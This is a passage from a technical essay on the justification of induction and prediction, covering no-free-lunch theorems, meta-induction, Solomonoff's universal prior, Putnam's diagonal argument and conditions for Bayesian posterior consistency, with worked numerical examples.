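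In the July 2022 revision of his 2021 paper, Wolpert accepts that there are guarantees of this kind. He points out that the no-free-lunch theorems compare algorithms in isolation, so they do not rule out correlations between the errors of different algorithms, which meta-induction exploits. But he denies that these guarantees justify induction as scientists practise it. Meta-induction can change its weights after every observation and draw on many methods, whereas scientists consider only a few theories at a time and rarely revise them. Wolpert also claims that Schurz favours the distribution that makes every frequency of outcomes equally probable, and he argues that thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict that distribution.

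Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that meta-induction is not bound to a particular prior. This is correct for the mathematical step, since the proof uses no probabilities of histories. But the guarantee is still relative to a list of methods, as it is for cross-validation.

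## Attempts to build a universal predictor

If a guarantee holds only relative to the prior or list that the user supplies, an obvious remedy is to include every possibility. The no-free-lunch theorems average over all possible histories, but most of these have no pattern, and nobody expects to predict them. A prior that covered every pattern anyone could describe might therefore be broad enough.

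Some tasks do have a universal method. If the eater wants only to estimate the long-run share of tasty breakfasts, the share observed so far converges to it whenever a long-run share exists. *Epistemology and theory of machine learning* (Sterkenburg, 2023) gives an example in which breakfast is tasty only at weekends, so the estimate approaches 2/7. In the 1930s the philosopher Hans Reichenbach hoped to justify induction this way, as a method that succeeds whenever success is possible. But the eater cannot tell from the figure 2/7 whether tomorrow's breakfast will be tasty. In 1963 Hilary Putnam published an argument against a universal method for prediction.

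### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam was criticising Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a programme to find formal rules for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. He thought it implausible that a rule could lead from observations to the best prediction without using a theory. He set two conditions for a universal predictor, and no predictor meets both. It should eventually detect every computable pattern, meaning every sequence of 0s and 1s that some program can print. It should also be computable itself, since otherwise nobody could use it.

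For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence that it predicts badly. At each step, we run the predictor on the sequence so far and make the next outcome the one it gives the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. The predictor never assigns a probability above 1/2 to the actual outcome, so its log-loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69, at every step. The sequence is computable because this procedure is itself a program, and another predictor that runs it predicts every outcome correctly.

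Laplace's rule is a simple victim. After k ones in n trials, it gives the next outcome a probability of (k+1)/(n+2) of being 1. Writing 1 for a tasty morning and 0 for any other, the construction goes as follows:

| Record so far | Forecast for 1 | Next outcome |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |

The outcomes alternate. After 100 mornings, the log-loss of Laplace's rule is 71.4, slightly worse than the 69.3 from forecasting 0.5 every day. A rule that predicts 0 on odd-numbered mornings and 1 on even-numbered ones makes no mistakes. Laplace's rule is Bayesian inference for independent tosses of a coin, with a flat prior on its unknown bias. It correctly learns that half the mornings are tasty, but its model contains no hypothesis in which the order matters.

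The eater could repair the rule by adding the alternating pattern to the model. But the repaired predictor would have its own diagonal sequence, and so would every later repaired version. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) quotes Putnam's conclusion that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine".

### Solomonoff's mixture of all programs

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed putting every computable hypothesis into a single Bayesian model. There are infinitely many programs, but one can number them, so each can have a positive weight without the total exceeding one.

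The best-known version uses a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. Imagine feeding it coin tosses in place of a program. The prior probability of a sequence x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum runs over the programs p that make the output begin with x and have no shorter initial part that already does so. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. The forecast that the next outcome is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

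If a program of L bits prints the true sequence, M(x) is at least 2^(−L) however long x becomes. As with the log-loss guarantee in the first section, it follows that the total log-loss never exceeds L · ln 2. Each forecast that assigns probability 1/2 or less to the actual outcome adds at least ln 2 to the total, so there can be at most L such forecasts. For example, if the shortest program for the sequence is 1,000 bits long, the predictor will assign the higher probability to the wrong outcome at most 1,000 times, even if the sequence is infinite.

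A similar bound on prediction error holds when the truth is a computable probability distribution. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) attributes this result to a 1978 theorem by Solomonoff. In the theorem's usual form, the expected sum of the squared differences between the forecasts and the true probabilities is at most 0.35 L, where L is the length of the shortest program for the true distribution. If L = 1,000, then on average fewer than 35,000 forecasts are off by more than 0.1, however long the run.

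Defenders regard the model as broad enough for any purpose. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the computable distributions include essentially any conceivable natural environment, because a computer can carry out any process that someone can describe precisely. But the computability of nature is still an assumption, and it is hard to test. Sterkenburg considers a defence that avoids it. Even if nature is not computable, the prediction methods that people can use presumably are. Since every computable predictor corresponds to a computable distribution, the mixture does as well as any computable predictor, up to a constant, on every sequence. This would fulfil Reichenbach's hope if people could use the mixture.

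### Why nobody can compute it

The mixture meets Putnam's first condition, so it must violate his second, computability. If it were computable, its diagonal sequence would be too, and the mixture would have to learn a sequence on which its forecasts never improve. The practical obstacle to computing it is that some programs run for ever without printing anything more, and no general test can identify them.

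Leonid Levin, who gave the theory a rigorous form around 1970, found an apparent solution. His version allows programs that may stall, so some probability is lost and the forecasts for 0 and 1 can add up to less than one. But a computer can approximate M(x) from below by running more programs for longer, with a running total that only rises towards the true value. The class of distributions that a computer can approximate in this way contains members that dominate all the others in the class, which is impossible for the class of computable distributions.

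Sterkenburg shows that this escape fails because a forecast is the ratio of two such numbers, and the ratio of two rising numbers can fall. If a computer could approximate the forecasts from below as well, it could search for a run of 1s long enough that the forecast for another 1 exceeds 1/2. The search would succeed, because "1 for ever" is a computable pattern. The computer could then print that run and a 0, search for a long enough run of 1s to follow what it has printed, and repeat these steps for ever. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gives less than 1/2 to each of infinitely many 0s, so it never learns the pattern, which contradicts its universality.

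A computer can therefore approximate the forecasts only in a weaker sense. Its successive answers eventually settle, but they may get worse along the way, and nobody can tell when they have settled. Anyone who needs a forecast by a deadline has to stop the calculation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable, and Putnam's diagonal argument applies to it. Allowing even less computable methods doesn't help, because one can repeat the argument at every level.

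Sterkenburg argues that if Putnam's two conditions are requirements, the right conclusion is that no universal prediction method exists, not that Solomonoff's predictor is the best compromise between them. If computability is not required, the plain mixture over computable distributions would suffice, and its probabilities sum to one, whereas those of Solomonoff's predictor can sum to less.

### The choice of universal machine

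The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or equivalently on the universal machine that runs it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) contrasts "natural" machines with "gruesome" ones. In an ordinary language, a program that prints 0 forever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then switches to 1s. A language whose basic instructions include the switch can make the second program shorter.

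Suppose the constant program takes 20 bits and the switching program 40 in the ordinary language, and these lengths are swapped in the gruesome one. The constant program then has about a million times the prior weight of the switching program in the ordinary language, and about a millionth of it in the gruesome language. Ten 0s in a row fit both programs perfectly, so observing them doesn't change either ratio. If these two programs dominated the mixture, a user of the ordinary language would be almost certain that the next outcome is 0, and a user of the gruesome language would be almost certain that it is 1.

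Neth relates this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald observed so far is green, but it is also "grue", meaning either green and already observed or blue and not yet observed. Whether "all emeralds are green" looks simpler than "all emeralds are grue" depends on which words one treats as basic.

The usual reply is that the differences disappear in the long run. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed translation program. If the translator takes 500 bits in each direction, the total log-losses of the two predictors never differ by more than 347 nats. Neth adds that, once the priors are adjusted so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols sum to 1, each prior gives probability 1 to the two sets of forecasts converging. These results are little help when the record is short. Sterkenburg points out that, for any finite sequence, one can choose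 two machines that make the ratio between its probabilities as large as one likes.

The usual reply to the problem of computability is to approximate the ideal, for example by stopping the search for programs after a fixed time. Solomonoff thought his prior could still serve as a "gold standard" for practical systems.

Neth's dilemma is that these two replies conflict. A usable approximation is a computable prior, and by Putnam's argument it gives probability zero to its own diagonal sequence. A second approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. The theorem that guarantees convergence then no longer applies, because it requires the two priors to assign probability zero to the same events.

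For example, one prior might treat every outcome as a fair coin toss. All its forecasts are ties, so its diagonal sequence is 000... A second prior might put half its weight on the fair coin and half on "0 for ever". After twenty 0s, the first prior still gives another 0 a probability of 0.5, while the second gives it a probability above 0.999999. If the 0s continue for ever, the two will never agree, and the second prior gave this outcome a probability of one half at the start. Neth cites a general theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart from 2018, which shows that if one prior gives positive probability to something to which another gives probability zero, the first must also give positive probability to the same evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement.

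Neither prior in this illustration is a serious approximation to Solomonoff's. Neth shows that approximations are not guaranteed to converge, but leaves open whether the ones people would actually build diverge. One could accept only approximations that agree about what is impossible, but they would then all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance. Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid that kind of substantive assumption.

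Much of the prior's appeal comes from its preference for short programs, which seems to justify Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations, mathematically. *Universal prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) concludes that this justification does not work. The proof of reliability requires every hypothesis to have a positive weight, and any computable assignment of positive weights produces a predictor in the same universal family. The proof does not use the preference for short programs. Wolpert likewise objects to attempts to refute the no-free-lunch theorems with this prior. Favouring hypotheses with short programs is one more assumption about which situations are probable.

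### Better learners, but no best one

Belot proves two kinds of result that extend Putnam's argument. In the simplest setting, a learner guesses each outcome outright and succeeds on a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes.

The first result is that every learner can be improved. For example, the learner that always guesses 0 succeeds on every sequence that ends in an unbroken run of 0s but fails on 0101... An improved learner starts by guessing 0 every time, then switches between this rule and the alternating rule after each mistake. It makes only one mistake on 0101... It also succeeds wherever the original did, because to fail it would have to make infinitely many mistakes while guessing 0, and "always 0" makes only finitely many on those sequences. The same construction can extend any learner to succeed on any countable list of additional sequences. If the learner is computable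 and a single program can print every sequence on the list, the improved learner is computable too.

The other result is that no learner can succeed on every sequence on which at least one other learner succeeds. Every learner has what Belot calls an evil twin, which always makes the opposite guess. If a learner is eventually always right on a sequence, its twin is eventually always wrong, so the two never succeed on the same sequence.

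These results still allow some learners to be ranked above others. The improved learner succeeds on everything the original does and more, which is a reason to prefer it even without assigning probabilities to histories. But the ranking has no top, and many pairs of learners, including every learner and its twin, cannot be compared in this way.

Belot also shows that each learner succeeds on only countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many. If a learner succeeds on a sequence, its guesses after some finite record match the rest of the sequence, and there are only countably many finite records.

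The comparison is subtler if a learner can succeed while still making mistakes for ever, as long as the proportion of its guesses that are wrong shrinks to zero. Each learner then succeeds on uncountably many sequences and fails on uncountably many others. Belot shows that the sequences on which it succeeds are still rare in a topological sense, which can be illustrated with a game. Two players take turns adding as many 0s and 1s as they like to a growing sequence, one trying to make the learner succeed and the other trying to make it fail. The player who wants it to fail can always win by adding enough outcomes the learner doesn't predict at each turn to bring its error rate back up to one half.

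The result holds for every learner, but it measures how many sequences are possible, not how often they occur in practice. A learner whose successes are rare in this sense may still succeed on every sequence that matters to its user.

### Meta-induction and its regret bound

Belot's improved learner switches between two predictors, while Schurz's meta-induction can use a larger pool. The mathematics behind meta-induction gives a numerical guarantee for any finite number of forecasts.

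Copying whichever predictor has done best so far can fail badly. Suppose the pool consists of "always tasty" and "never tasty", and the forecaster must choose one of the two guesses each morning. A hostile kitchen that knows the forecaster's method can serve the opposite of each guess. After 200 mornings the forecaster has been wrong every time, while one of the two predictors has been right at least 100 times. Sterkenburg explains in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that the remedy is to hedge by forecasting a weighted average of the predictors' forecasts.

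In the standard scheme, each predictor's weight is proportional to exp(−η · its total loss so far), where η controls how quickly the weights respond to losses. With two predictors and 200 mornings, a good choice is η = 0.167. If 15 of the first 20 mornings were tasty, "always tasty" has a loss of 5 and "never tasty" a loss of 15. Their weights are then 0.84 and 0.16, so the forecaster gives a tasty breakfast a probability of 0.84.

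Suppose that each loss lies between 0 and 1 and that the loss of an averaged forecast is no higher than the average of the losses. This is true if the loss is the probability given to the wrong outcome. Then for m predictors and n forecasts,

total loss of the forecaster − total loss of the best predictor ≤ √( (n/2) · ln m ).

The difference on the left is known as the regret. To derive the bound, add up the quantities exp(−η · loss) over all the predictors. The sum starts at m and, after n rounds, is still at least exp(−η · loss of the best predictor). In each round, by the inequality of Hoeffding's used earlier for ERM, the logarithm of the sum falls by at least η times the forecaster's loss, minus η²/8. Combining these facts gives

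regret ≤ (ln m)/η + ηn/8,

and the right-hand side is smallest at η = √(8 ln m / n), where it equals the bound. A user who does not know n in advance can let η shrink as the run goes on, at the price of a somewhat larger constant.

With 1,000 predictors and 10,000 forecasts, the regret is at most 186, or 0.019 per forecast. This is the same figure as for ERM with 1,000 rules and 10,000 cases, but here the data do not have to be i.i.d. The bound holds even if the kitchen changes its supplier or tries to mislead the forecaster. However, it covers only forecasts already made, so the predictor with the best record may still do badly tomorrow.

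The method that Schurz first discussed weights each predictor by how far it has outperformed the forecaster, and ignores those that have not. Its bound is weaker, at √(m/n) per forecast, or 0.316 in the same example. For log-loss, the exponential scheme with η = 1 and equal starting weights is Bayesian inference, so the constant bound from the first section applies, which here is ln m.

### Optimal relative to a pool

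The regret bound does not make meta-induction a universal predictor. If the pool contains only computable predictors, the meta-inductive forecaster is also computable, so it has a diagonal sequence. On that sequence it loses at least 1/2 per forecast, or at least 5,000 over 10,000 forecasts. If the pool has 1,000 predictors, the regret bound implies that even the best of them lost at least 4,814. The guarantee still holds, because no predictor in the pool did much better than tossing a coin. However, a program outside the pool predicts the sequence perfectly. Adding that program to the pool produces a new forecaster, which has its own diagonal sequence.

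People also invent new prediction methods over time, so the pool of methods grows. Sterkenburg's 2019 follow-up paper, also called *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, argues that Schurz's justification needs a notion of optimality that can handle this growth.

Wolpert disputes Schurz's claim to have solved Hume's problem, but he does not object to combining predictors. He reports that stacking, a technique that learns how best to combine other algorithms, outperformed 203 of them at predicting links in networks.

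Wolpert's counterexample again compares cross-validation with anti-cross-validation. In some situations where two candidates always make opposite predictions, anti-cross-validation does better than a coin toss and cross-validation does worse. Wolpert concludes that a meta-inductive method can fail where another method succeeds.

Schurz accepts the example but replies that the optimality theorem covers only methods whose predictions the forecaster can access. Once the forecaster can see the anti-inductive method's predictions, the forecaster's success rate will converge to that method's wherever that method is best. This answers the objection to the theorem but also confirms that the guarantee depends on which methods are in the pool. The meta-inductive method with the enlarged pool has its own opposite, which does well in other situations.

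Wolpert also argues that a low regret is no reason to prefer a method by the usual standards of Bayesian decision theory, which judge methods by their expected loss under the user's prior. Under a uniform prior, every method has the same expected loss. Schurz replies that the uniform prior gives probability zero to all the infinite histories in which meta-induction outperforms inferior methods, although there are uncountably many of them and they are the only ones in which intelligent prediction has any chance. Schurz concedes that the forecaster incurs a small regret in short runs, but defends this because meta-induction combines high success in regular environments with protection against heavy losses in hostile ones. This is a good argument for anyone who gives regular histories some probability, but someone certain of the uniform prior would have no reason to accept it.

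Even if the mathematical step succeeds, Schurz needs the empirical premise that induction has the best record so far. Sterkenburg suggests reading "induction" as scientific method as a whole, competing with alternatives such as horoscopes. Most people would accept that science has predicted better than these. But the argument then justifies following science only for now, because meta-induction would shift its weight to horoscopes if they forecast better for long enough.

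## A prior that includes the truth and still misleads

No computable prior can cover every computable pattern, but many problems do not require a prior that does. With i.i.d. data, there is only one distribution to learn, and a prior can spread its weight over all the candidates. Enough data will lead any such prior to the right answer if there are finitely many possible outcomes. With infinitely many, however, the posterior can become certain of a wrong answer, even though the prior gave positive weight to distributions arbitrarily close to the true one.

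### From a coin to an infinite die

A posterior is consistent at a distribution if, when the data come from that distribution, the posterior weight of every neighbourhood of it tends to 1 as the data accumulate. Take a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. After S heads in n tosses, Bayes's rule multiplies the prior weight of each value θ by θ^S · (1 − θ)^(n−S). A wrong value loses weight relative to the true one at a rate that depends on its KL divergence from the truth, which is the extra expected log-loss from forecasting with the wrong value. Forecasting 0.6 for this coin adds 0.0216 to the expected log-loss per toss. After 1,000 tosses, the likelihood of 0.7 is typically about e^21.6, or 2.4 billion, times that of 0.6.

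A prior that favoured values near 0.6 by a million to one would therefore only delay the right answer. The posterior fails only if the prior gives no weight to some interval around 0.7. The same is true of a six-sided die. In *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963), David Freedman proved that with finitely many outcomes, the posterior is consistent at a distribution exactly when the prior gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of that distribution.

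*On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) uses the term "infinite die" for the simplest case with infinitely many outcomes, in which each roll produces a positive integer. An example is the number of coin tosses up to and including the first head. If heads has probability 1/4, this number follows the geometric distribution with parameter 1/4, and a quarter of the rolls are 1s. Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of this distribution. Yet when the rolls come from this distribution, the posterior converges to the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4, under which three quarters of the rolls are 1s. A Bayesian using this prior sees a 1 on about a quarter of the rolls but becomes increasingly certain that the long-run share is three quarters. Estimates based only on how often each number came up would converge to the true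 distribution.

An invented prior of the same type shows how this can happen. It gives half its weight to the wrong distribution, Q, and divides the rest among distributions P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Each Pₘ has the same shape as the true distribution up to m, but gives larger numbers a probability of zero. Pₘ approaches the truth as m grows, so every neighbourhood of the truth has positive weight. But the weight of Pₘ is proportional to e^(−2^m), which shrinks extremely fast.

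A single roll above m rules out Pₘ. After 1,000 rolls the largest number so far is typically about 26, so only P₂₆ and its successors remain possible. They fit the data better than Q by a factor of about 10^954, but their combined prior weight is about 10^(−29,000,000). More rolls make this worse because they rule out more of the distributions near the truth. Freedman's own construction used one sequence approaching the truth and another approaching the wrong distribution. Kleijn (2016) notes in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* that the posterior would have been consistent if the prior had put more weight far along the sequence approaching the truth.

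The coin's guarantee does not extend to the infinite die, because a neighbourhood there restricts only finitely many probabilities and leaves the tail free. Freedman argued that finite data carry information about only finitely many outcomes, while the statistician has to draw conclusions about all of them. A strong prejudice about the tail can then ruin the estimate. The log-loss guarantee still holds in the invented example, but only relative to distributions with positive prior weight. The true distribution has zero prior weight, and Q's log loss is about 2.2 higher per roll than the true distribution's.

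### The topological sense in which failure is typical

Freedman proved in 1965 that such failures are typical for the infinite die, in the same topological sense in which Belot found a learner's successes to be rare. Among all pairs of a true distribution and a prior, those for which the posterior is consistent form a meagre set. A set is meagre if it is a union of countably many sets, each so full of gaps that every region contains a smaller region with none of its points. The rational numbers, for example, are meagre among the real numbers.

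The idea of the proof, as Kleijn describes it, is that close to any prior there is another that gives weight to only finitely many distributions, all but one of which give some integer zero probability. If every integer actually has positive probability, the data eventually rule out every distribution except that one, which can be wrong. For a typical pair of true distribution and prior, the posterior does not even settle on one wrong answer, because for any non-empty open set of distributions there are arbitrarily large sample sizes at which the set's expected posterior weight is close to 1.

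Like Belot's result, Freedman's theorem does not show how often failures occur in practice. Priors that are consistent everywhere lie arbitrarily close to every prior, just as rational numbers lie arbitrarily close to every real number. Freedman built such priors by a method now called stick-breaking, which breaks a random fraction off a stick of length 1 to give the probability of rolling a 1, then a random fraction off what remains to give the probability of a 2, and so on. A user with definite opinions about the first hundred numbers can specify those freely and let independent breaks determine the rest. Kleijn concludes from Freedman's theorem only that consistency requires a further condition on the prior.

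### Estimating a centre when the noise is unknown

Diaconis and Freedman's main example is a common statistical task, estimating an unknown quantity θ from noisy measurements. Each measurement is θ plus random noise, whose distribution is symmetric around zero but otherwise unknown. A Bayesian needs a prior for θ, here a normal distribution, and another for the noise distribution. S. R. Dalal had proposed a Dirichlet process for the noise in 1979. This is a prior over distributions, and the user specifies it with a base distribution, which is a best guess, and a number that sets how many observations the guess counts as. Diaconis and Freedman used a version restricted to symmetric distributions, with a Cauchy base. The Cauchy distribution has a single peak and much heavier tails than the normal.

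They then chose a true noise density that is smooth, symmetric and zero outside a finite interval. It has three peaks, with the highest in the middle. If the true centre is 0, there is a wrong value γ such that, for large samples, the Bayesian estimate is close to either γ or −γ, each with probability near 1/2. The sample mean and the sample median both converge to 0 on the same data.

The Cauchy base causes this. When all the measurements differ, as they do with continuous noise, the Bayesian estimate is a weighted average of two others. One is an average of midpoints between pairs of measurements. The other is the estimate a Bayesian would make who was certain that the noise was Cauchy, and for some noise densities it dominates. That Bayesian weights each θ by the product of the terms 1/(1 + (X − θ)²) over the measurements X. For n measurements, the product is roughly e^(−nH(θ)), where

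H(θ) = expected value of ln(1 + (X − θ)²),

so the posterior gathers wherever H is lowest.

Diaconis and Freedman's sketch uses noise that is always either a or −a, with a greater than 1. H then has a local peak at the true centre and its lowest points at √(a² − 1) and −√(a² − 1). *The second coming of Cauchy* (Yao, 2019) gives these formulas. For a = 3, the lowest points are at about 2.83 and −2.83. The table compares the loss for two candidate centres, with constants left out, when half the measurements are at a and half at −a.

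| Candidate centre | Cauchy cost of a measurement at 3 | Cauchy cost of a measurement at −3 | Average Cauchy cost | Average normal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 4.5 |
| 2.83 | 0.03 | 3.55 | 1.79 | 8.5 |

Because the Cauchy distribution has heavy tails, a centre can fit half the data almost perfectly without a large penalty for treating the other half as outliers. After 100 measurements, evenly split between the two points, the posterior favours 2.83 over the true centre by a factor of about 10^22. It favours the mirror image, −2.83, equally, so the choice between them depends on chance. Each extra measurement at 3 multiplies the odds in favour of 2.83 by 34, and in 100 measurements one side typically has several more than the other. The posterior then concentrates almost entirely on that side, until the other side has more measurements. To obtain a proper noise density,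 Diaconis and Freedman smooth the two points into the side peaks of their three-peaked curve.

With a normal base, the penalty is half the squared distance, whose average is lowest at the mean, and Yao reports that the posterior then converges to the true centre. A Cauchy base is also safe if the true noise density rises to one peak and then falls. The right answer in the example is the point between the two clusters of data, because θ is by definition the centre of symmetry. This answers Yao's doubt about whether the example is a counterexample at all. Yao finds it odd to prefer a posterior that concentrates between the clusters, where there are no data.

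### Doob's theorem

These failures are compatible with a theorem that seems to rule them out. In the late 1940s, Joseph Doob proved that if the true distribution is drawn at random from the prior, the posterior converges to it with probability one. The proof treats the posterior average of any bounded quantity as a forecast that the Bayesian revises with each observation. These forecasts converge to the one the Bayesian would make after seeing the whole infinite sequence of observations. By the law of large numbers, that sequence determines the true distribution, so the final forecast is correct.

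By Doob's theorem, Bayesians can be certain, under their own prior, that they will find the truth. The theorem allows a set of exceptions to which the prior gives probability zero. Barron, Schervish and Wasserman (1999), in *The Consistency of Posterior Distributions in Nonparametric Problems*, point out that this guarantee can mean very little. If a prior puts all its weight on one density, the theorem applies, yet the posterior is wrong whenever any other density is true.

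*A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) replies that this criticism misses the point, since a well-chosen prior can guarantee consistency on a very large set. For the coin, a prior with positive density everywhere guarantees consistency except possibly on a set of values with total length zero. The reply is weaker when the unknown is a whole distribution, as the paper accepts. A Dirichlet process produces only discrete distributions, which put all their probability on a countable set of points, so the set of all continuous distributions, including every bell curve, has prior probability zero. The posterior may still be consistent for them, but Doob's theorem cannot establish it.

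Freedman thought the theorem completely satisfactory if nature selects the truth by a known random mechanism. He thought it important for someone who chooses a prior for convenience to know where the method fails. Diaconis and Freedman agree that a statistician with a genuinely sharp prior should use it and can dismiss the exceptions as "an irrelevant nuisance", but they warn the many statisticians who choose priors pragmatically.

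### Would anyone use such a prior?

Freedman admitted to constructing the 1963 priors "with malice aforethought", and Diaconis and Freedman summarise the Bayesian reaction as "Oh, nobody would ever use a prior like that." One had to know the true distribution to build a prior that missed it. The location problem partly answered this objection, since Dalal had recommended Dirichlet priors for it. Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, had also shown that a Dirichlet prior can become inconsistent when mixed with a point mass on a single distribution. Harold Jeffreys had suggested similar priors for testing hypotheses.

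Linero (2026), in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, describes a mistake he came across as a reviewer. An analyst used a Dirichlet process but did not know how many observations the base distribution should be worth, so the analyst gave this number, α, a prior in order to learn it from the data. However, a Dirichlet process with a small α tends to produce many repeated values. With α = 1, the probability that ten observations are all different is one in 3.6 million. Continuous data never repeat, so each new observation is evidence for a larger α, which pulls the estimate towards the base distribution.

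The result depends on the tail of the prior for α. A half-normal prior has a thin enough tail to keep the posterior consistent. With an exponential prior, the posterior converges to a blend of the truth and the base distribution. If that prior has a mean of 1, the blend is about 68 per cent truth and 32 per cent base by Linero's formula. With a half-Cauchy prior, the posterior converges to the base distribution, so the data have in effect no influence. An analyst who fixed α at 1 would have avoided this problem, since the base would have a weight of only 1 in 10,001 after 10,000 observations. Linero suggests choosing α by its predictive score on held-out observations, which is a form of cross-validation.

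Flat priors can also fail. In *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, Diaconis and Freedman (1998) studied the prediction of a noisy number from an unlimited list of yes-or-no features. They mixed priors on functions of the first feature, the first two, and so on. The estimates are consistent for every true function when the priors in the mixture are standard normal, but usually inconsistent when they are flat.

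The Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley gave a different defence in *The 1988 Wald Memorial Lectures* (Lindley, 1990). He accepts that the 1986 examples are disturbing but attributes the problem to the mathematics of infinity. Reordering the terms of some infinite series can change their sum, which never happens with finite sums, yet nobody gives up addition. On this view, the task is to find the conditions under which the good behaviour of finite problems extends to infinite ones. That is reasonable, but it does not make the failures harmless in finite samples. In the two-point sketch, the Cauchy likelihood is already badly wrong after 100 measurements. Diaconis and Freedman expected the same oscillation in large finite samples whenever there are many unknowns, though they had not yet quantified it.

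They also gave Bayesians who reject the idea of a true distribution two reasons to care about consistency. First, under mild conditions, a prior is consistent exactly when every other Bayesian, whatever their prior, is sure that the two Bayesians' forecasts will come to agree. Second, a user can test a prior before seeing any real data by inventing some, computing the posterior and asking whether it is acceptable, and doing this with three-peaked data would have exposed the problem with the Cauchy base.

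### Conditions that guarantee consistency

In 1965, Lorraine Schwartz published a condition that excludes these failures. It requires the prior to give positive weight to the set of distributions within any given KL divergence of the truth, however small. After n observations, a distribution with divergence d has roughly e^(−nd) times the likelihood of the truth. Distributions with divergence below 0.01 therefore keep a combined weight of at least about e^(−0.01n) times their prior weight. If the data can distinguish the truth from everything outside a neighbourhood, the weight outside falls faster than the weight of distributions within a small enough divergence of the truth, and the posterior moves into the neighbourhood. In the invented example, every Pₘ gives zero probability to numbers that do occur, so its divergence from the truth is infinite. The discrete distributions that a Dirichlet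 process produces also have infinite divergence from the truth when the data are continuous.

The condition is sufficient for consistency but not necessary. Kleijn's example is a density on an interval of known width but unknown position. If the position is even slightly wrong, some observations will fall outside the interval, which makes the KL divergence infinite. The posterior is still consistent.

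Schwartz's neighbourhoods are also fairly broad, because they compare averages. A density that jumps rapidly between 0 and 2 on the interval from 0 to 1 can count as close to the uniform density, which equals 1 throughout. To ensure that the density itself converges, Barron and colleagues also require the prior to give exponentially little weight to very rough densities. They include an example by Andrew Barron that satisfies Schwartz's condition but not this one. The true density is uniform, and half the prior weight is on densities that equal 2 on half of many tiny intervals and 0 on the others. With 20 observations, a density that equals 2 at every one of them makes the data about a million times more probable than the true density does, and about one in a million of these rough densities equals 2 at all 20. The two factors cancel, so the rough densities as a group lose hardly any weight.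 The other half of the prior weight is on smooth densities, but so little of it is near the uniform density that the rough densities repeatedly gain almost all the posterior weight.

In *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*, Bariletto and Walker (2025) studied what must happen for a posterior to fail in this way. They consider models in which no density that keeps posterior weight can fit the data better than the truth by more than some fixed factor per observation. If Schwartz's condition holds in such a model and the posterior still fails, it must repeatedly give weight to densities that fit better than the truth by a factor of about e^(γn) after n observations, for some positive γ. The prior weight of those densities must then be close to e^(−γn), because a much smaller weight would leave them negligible in the posterior and a much larger one would make the data far more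 probable under the prior than under the truth, which almost never happens. In Barron's example, the only known one of its kind, γ is ln 2, and they show that the posterior is consistent at every density in the model except the uniform one.

Bariletto and Walker argue that this kind of inconsistency is no practical concern, because nobody could match a prior to the data so precisely without knowing the true distribution. The theorem proves the match, but the claim that nobody could achieve it in practice is a judgement about how people build priors. Neither the theorem nor the judgement applies to Freedman's prior, the location problem or Linero's analyst, because all three violate Schwartz's condition.

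## Bayesian regression when the model is wrong but useful

Most of the failures in the previous section came from priors that put too little weight near the true distribution. Bayesian inference can also go wrong when the prior puts ample weight on the best hypothesis in the model, if the model is misspecified, meaning that none of its hypotheses is exactly true. Most models used in practice are misspecified to some degree. For example, a regression may describe the average outcome correctly but be wrong about the noise around it.

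Many users expect the posterior to settle in that case on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. For linear regression this would usually be good enough. If a hypothesis assumes normal noise with variance σ², its expected log-loss is

(expected squared error) / (2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²).

For any σ², the coefficients with the lowest log-loss also have the lowest squared error. The best σ² equals that squared error, so it correctly measures the best hypothesis's accuracy.

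### An experiment with harmless-looking data

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, tested this expectation on artificial data. For each case, they tossed a fair coin. On heads, they set every covariate (numerical feature) and the outcome to exactly 0. On tails, they drew the covariates X₁, X₂ and so on independently from a standard normal distribution, and set the outcome to Y = 0.1(X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) plus normal noise with variance 1/20. About half the data therefore lay at a single point, which is on the true regression line. In a control experiment, they generated every case by the tails procedure but with noise variance 1/40, which is the average noise variance in the main experiment.

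In the Bayesian's model, Y is a linear function of the first p covariates plus normal noise with constant variance. The number p ranges from 0 to 50, or to 100 in a second version. The priors are standard. The prior weight on p falls slowly as p grows, the coefficients have normal priors centred at zero, and the noise variance has an inverse-gamma prior. The model is wrong only in assuming constant noise variance. It contains the true regression function, with p = 4, and the best hypothesis combines this function with a noise variance of 1/40. That hypothesis has an expected squared error of 0.025.

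Grünwald and van Ommen averaged the results over 30 runs and recorded the squared error on new cases, the most probable value of p, and the ratio of the actual squared error to the error expected under the posterior. In the control, Bayesian inference did very well on all three measures, and allowing 100 covariates instead of 50 made almost no difference.

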